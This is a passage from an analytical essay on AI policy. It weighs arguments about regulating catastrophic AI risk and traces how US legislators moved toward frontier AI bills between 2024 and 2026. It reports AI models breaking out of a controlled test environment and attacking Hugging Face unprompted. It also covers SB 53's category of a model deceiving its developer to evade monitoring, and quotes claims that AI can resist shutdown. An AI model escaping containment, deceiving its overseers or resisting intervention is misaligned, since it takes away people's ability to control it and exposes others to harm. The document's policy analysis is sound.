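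Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the first premise. The success of ChatGPT explains the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI investment in a year, to $25.2 billion, better than fear of extinction does. Executives dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries too, usually by playing down the dangers. Politicians haven't neglected present harms either. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, signed several other California bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. On the second premise, attention to one danger can increase attention to others, though Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

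One of these researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development. That would matter if readers had to trust their conclusion, though anyone can check which bills Newsom signed. But a few examples can't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. An experiment can at least test how mentioning it affects individual readers.

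*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes, including both kinds of risk, on how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were and how serious they would be, though not every experiment asked for all three ratings.

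The headlines about extinction had the expected effect on fear of extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The results for present harms were:

| What participants rated | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
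| Seriousness of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first of these six results, +0.18, was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing several hypotheses. This result counts against the distraction argument, since concern about present harms rose. The fall of 0.42 points supports the argument and came very close to significance, but it did not recur in the larger third study. In every group, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

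This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about deepfakes, but much weaker evidence about governments. Participants read a few headlines once, answered questions immediately and could rate every risk as highly as they liked. A legislature has to choose, because time spent on one bill cannot be spent on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions.

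Solender reported that in September 2026 the US House had four working days left before the election. During a week of headlines about extinction, its Republican leaders planned a vote on data centres and gave no sign of a broader effort to regulate AI. Talk of extinction had not pushed that present-day issue aside, though one week is too little to test the general claim.

Where time and money are limited, the distraction argument is an ordinary claim about trade-offs, and an advocate of early action should count the benefit of whatever a government would otherwise have done. Price thinks it is inefficient to treat the two kinds of risk separately. Incident reports and access for independent testers can reveal both a biased hiring tool and a model that deceives its developers, so spending on them doesn't take much away from either cause. Superintelligence research competes more directly with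 fraud enforcement.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government that acts on a forecast, unlike someone who publishes odds on a horse race, owes people an explanation, even if the forecaster's number happens to be right. The explanation has to come from the forecaster. They base this on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". The duty to explain is greater when a policy is burdensome and the burden falls mostly on some people, as it would if a government restricted the open release of AI models.

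Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a government may use a hunch to force people to give something up, even though an expected-value maximiser should act on a hunch if it is the best available probability. On their view, a law could have a high expected value and still be illegitimate, so their objection goes beyond unreliable estimates.

Advocates of early action can reply that inaction imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. If a company builds a system that has a 5% chance of killing everyone, it risks the lives of people who will never own its shares or use its products. Those people could reasonably disagree that the system is safe enough. Price makes the related point that doing nothing is one option among others and needs a justification too. Lord Strasburger told the House of Lords that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. Companies in both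 industries have to satisfy a regulator that they are safe, rather than the public having to prove that they are dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that aviation has accident records and nuclear power has well-understood physics, so citizens can examine the reasons for those rules. With AI, reasonable people dispute whether the danger exists. Some people also see a moral difference between a government that restricts its citizens and one that fails to stop a private company from endangering them. But protecting people from one another is one of a government's most basic jobs, so this difference can't justify ignoring the risk entirely.

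Both sides' principle would produce deadlock if it gave every reasonable person a veto, since some would veto the restriction and others would veto the risk. Under a workable version, the government would publish its reasons and let the public and its representatives judge them. Those reasons don't have to include a probability. A minister could point to specific incidents, describe what current methods of control can't do, and explain why a proposed limit would help. Citizens can examine reasons like these but not a bare statement that the risk is 10%, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a statement would be a poor basis for a ban.

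Companies now make most of these decisions. Baroness Cass, an independent peer, quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that companies alone should not make "all of the judgment calls" about how to build AI. She objected that executives are deciding how to teach AI systems to value human life. If a restriction needs public reasons because it takes away some people's freedom, so does letting companies go ahead, because everyone else bears part of the risk.

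## What has changed sceptical policymakers' minds

In 2024, several American politicians who took AI's dangers seriously still thought it was too early for binding rules against catastrophe. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The argument for early action had changed little, so it can't explain the shift on its own. In the meantime, AI models had hacked a real company, people who build AI had issued public warnings, voters had grown more worried, and some AI companies had begun asking for regulation.

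### Concern without a law

In April 2024, the Republican senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of the largest AI models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* quotes Romney's view that the proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses". Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had just issued a plan for AI legislation. The plan and its supporting material mentioned existential risk only once.

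Companies had been lobbying against regulation. IBM's head of privacy told one of Schumer's briefings that AI was not an existential risk and didn't need a licensing system. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that 460 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023, almost three times as many as in 2022. Lawmakers and lobbyists partly credited this campaign for the lack of legislation.

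Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative with a computer science degree, signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He already thought the danger deserved attention, but he wasn't sure what to do about it. When Roll Call later asked him about AI that might explain how to build a chemical or biological weapon, he said, "we're still gathering data".

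Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the House AI task force with Lieu, was more dismissive. In Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that "evil robots" don't keep him up at night, but AI's ability to piece together people's private data does. He wanted existing agencies to regulate AI within their own sectors. Nextgov's *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation* (2025) reports that he was still recommending this in April 2025.

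### Newsom's veto and the law he signed a year later

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including keeping the ability to shut a model down. It would also have created a state board to oversee them. Eight Democrats from California's delegation in Congress opposed the bill, writing that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" (Roll Call, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

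Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was a demand for evidence, as people usually say, but he also wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Many of his objections concerned the bill's design. It selected models by the money and computation spent on them, so it could miss a small but dangerous model while imposing strict standards on the most basic uses of a large one. Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, and other experts for an "empirical, science-based" analysis of where the most advanced models were heading, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

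A year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that bills in several states had shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. SB 53 makes large developers publish their plans for assessing and reducing risks and for keeping their models secure. It also addresses loss of control. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the bill's "critical safety incidents" include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

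Newsom had already accepted the need to act before a catastrophe, and the incidents of 2026 had not happened yet, so the main difference between 2024 and 2025 was the bill. SB 53 is mostly process regulation, the kind that Casper and colleagues would adopt without waiting for more evidence. An advocate can sometimes win a sceptic's support by asking for less, even if the sceptic's estimate of the danger stays the same.

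### From Mythos to the July attack

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected customers. On 16 April, members of a House subcommittee met AI executives and academics for a roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that many of them were worried about Mythos. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but urged the government to fund safety research seriously.

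Such worries did not immediately change what legislators proposed. On 27 April, Lieu and Obernolte introduced a bill that combined more than 20 earlier proposals. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) lists the bill's main subjects as standards, research, the government's own use of AI, and help for workers and small businesses.

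Obernolte went much further on 4 June, when he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have made developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks. ArcaMax quotes the head of Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praising the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control. The group's head opposed a provision that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

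Obernolte had moved from sector-by-sector regulation to rules for the developers themselves before OpenAI's models attacked anyone and before Anthropic's staff spoke out, so neither can explain the change. Mythos is a more plausible cause. The lawyer Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate after Mythos was announced, most visibly among Trump administration officials. But Obernolte had wanted a unified federal policy since at least 2025, and Congress would find it hard to override laws like SB 53 without replacing them. He may have accepted safety rules partly to get a single national standard.

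On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities. The Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that they broke out of a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face without human direction.

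Two days later, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut off those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to do any of these if a system was able to cause catastrophic harm, and each violation could cost up to $20 million. Lieu said powerful AI systems can "go rogue" and "even resist human intervention", according to MLex's *US Reps. Lieu, Moran introduce AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026). In August he urged Congress to pass the bill that year because models were "already" hacking other companies.

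Obernolte and Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act on the same day. It grew out of their June draft, so the attack can't have prompted most of its contents. Lieu and Moran probably didn't write their bill from scratch in two days either. The attack probably drew attention to these bills more than it inspired them. One of FRONTIER's sponsors, the California Democrat Scott Peters, had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 two years earlier (Government Technology, *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*). He may have become more worried, or he may just prefer federal rules to state ones.

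### The warnings in September

After Jacob Coxon's warning on 8 September, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him publicly. Solender reported that within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted Congress to hold a special session on AI.

The most direct evidence that a messenger changed something concerns a bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. Anonymous sources with knowledge of the talks told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Cruz accused the AI companies of rent-seeking later that month, but a senator can distrust the people who give a warning and still think it prudent to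 negotiate a law.

Other Republicans gave their reasons for rejecting Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. Senator Thom Tillis said that anyone telling the president it was a hoax should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Senator John Kennedy feared that AI could become like "an independent species" that no longer works for people. Senator Kevin Cramer objected on political grounds, calling Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", Raw Story reported.

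Obernolte now said, "The sooner we can act, the better." According to Prior, he told reporters that there had been "warning shots" and that he feared a "Chernobyl moment" that would harm people. His position had changed a lot since he joked about robots, but he had not adopted the whole argument for early action. Someone can want rules to prevent an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, which humanity survived, and still regard extinction as science fiction.

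Congress did not act before the election. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce an AI kill-switch bill, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a federal testing programme. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Congress had no timetable for a vote on any of the three proposals.

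### The bills in December 2026

By 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, considered three frontier AI bills serious. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much else they require:

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
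|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or public use |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Developers need approval to release a model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

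The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the pace of development. It would let the regulator limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research done by AI systems. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, a long delay given that a new model can change the debate within weeks.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. He may still be worried about the danger and object only to losing the national standard he wanted.

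Despite Trump's "hoax" posts, the White House has told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. The administration's actions suggest it was already treating advanced models as dangerous enough to check before release.

### Who was already persuaded

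*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to measure the views of every member of Congress. One AI model searched for members' public statements, and another scored the members on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most tasks), how worried they were about existential risk, and how much they focused on China. About 20 members took AGI seriously. The search found no substantial statements on AI from 151 others.

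Not all policymakers who took powerful AI seriously came to worry about losing control of it. The author names 21 members and describes seven of them, including six Republicans, as mainly concerned with beating China. These seven accept the first step in Carlsmith's chain, and perhaps the second, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion from people who want to slow down.

The survey seems to predate Mythos, which makes it a useful baseline. Its list included Lieu, Moran, Beyer, Sanders, Hawley and Blumenthal, all of whom its author judged to be concerned about safety. These six went on to sponsor much of the legislation of 2026, and Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licences for advanced models as early as August 2023. Incidents gave the six an audience but did not change their minds. Obernolte, Trahan, Schiff, Maloy and Kennedy were not on the list, so they are better candidates for having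 changed their minds.

The author calls the scores noisy and checked only some of them. The scores also depend on what members have said in public, and a member who says little about AI may have strong views on it. Repeating the survey now would show whether members talk differently after the incidents, though it wouldn't show why.

### Incidents, voters or companies

A simple explanation is that events confirmed part of the argument. In a 2024 letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats, Zoe Lofgren complained of "hypothetical existential risks". Since then, a model has escaped a test and attacked a company without anyone telling it to. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that after the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts, it "should now be clear" that advanced AI poses catastrophic and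 plausibly existential risks.

But the attack doesn't confirm the later steps, that AI systems would try to gain lasting power and that people would be unable to stop them. It should change someone's mind more if it would have been surprising without a real danger. A sceptic who puts the chance of an eventual loss of control at 5%, and thinks such an attack was twice as likely if that danger is real, should raise the estimate to about 9.5%. Someone who thinks careless testing would have produced the attack whether or not the danger is real should hardly change their estimate.

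Hawley's letter to OpenAI supports the careless-testing interpretation. He called the test "reckless" and criticised the company's reported failure to respond properly once it discovered the problem. If he is right, the attack was a failure of ordinary security, made worse by unusually capable software. Legislators don't have to decide whether he is right before voting for a kill switch or compulsory incident reports, since these would help against both careless companies and AI that resists control. Support for such a bill is therefore weak evidence that a politician has accepted the argument about extinction. Support for limits on how quickly models improve would be better evidence, because poor containment alone doesn't justify them.

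Policymakers may instead be responding to electoral pressure. Bill Foster, a Democrat and physicist, says AI is one of the main subjects his voters raise, and often the first. Moran now argues that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed the election for the alarm itself, saying 49 days before the vote that "a catastrophe is created, the media gets spun up."

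Electoral pressure explains what politicians said better than what they did. If Republican leaders had thought voters would punish them for inaction, they would have had good reason to hold a vote in September, but they sent the House home instead. The SAFE and MONITOR bills appeared a month after the midterms, when their sponsors had no immediate election to win. However, Democrats take control of Congress in January, and many of them had said before the election that they would deal with AI in 2027. The effect of voters is also hard to separate from that of the incidents, because reading about the incidents may have worried voters.

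The companies changed their position too. In 2024, lobbyists were partly responsible for the lack of AI laws. By September 2026, OpenAI was emailing congressional offices to ask for "foundational AI safety legislation". The change makes it easier for legislators who fear harming an important industry to vote yes, even if their view of the danger hasn't changed. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the companies' requests made Cruz and several other Republicans suspicious.

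The order of events suggests that Mythos and the July attack explain the timing of the shift better than the alternatives do. The 2023 extinction statement had famous signatories and made the same basic case, yet a year later it had produced almost no legislation. Obernolte's draft appeared within two months of Mythos. The earlier arguments also mattered because they had persuaded members such as Lieu and Beyer, who had proposals ready when their colleagues became interested. But this is one sequence of events in one country, and there is no comparable Congress without incidents to measure it against. By mid-September, members were reacting to a cyberattack, a resignation, appeals from chief executives and an approaching election all at once.

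Politicians' explanations are only a partial guide to what changed their minds, since they choose reasons that their listeners will accept. A commenter on the LessWrong survey who works in politics recommended comparing members' statements with their votes, because any bill has flaws that can serve as an excuse for opposing it. The first floor vote on one of the three bills will show how many members who called for urgent action will support a particular law.
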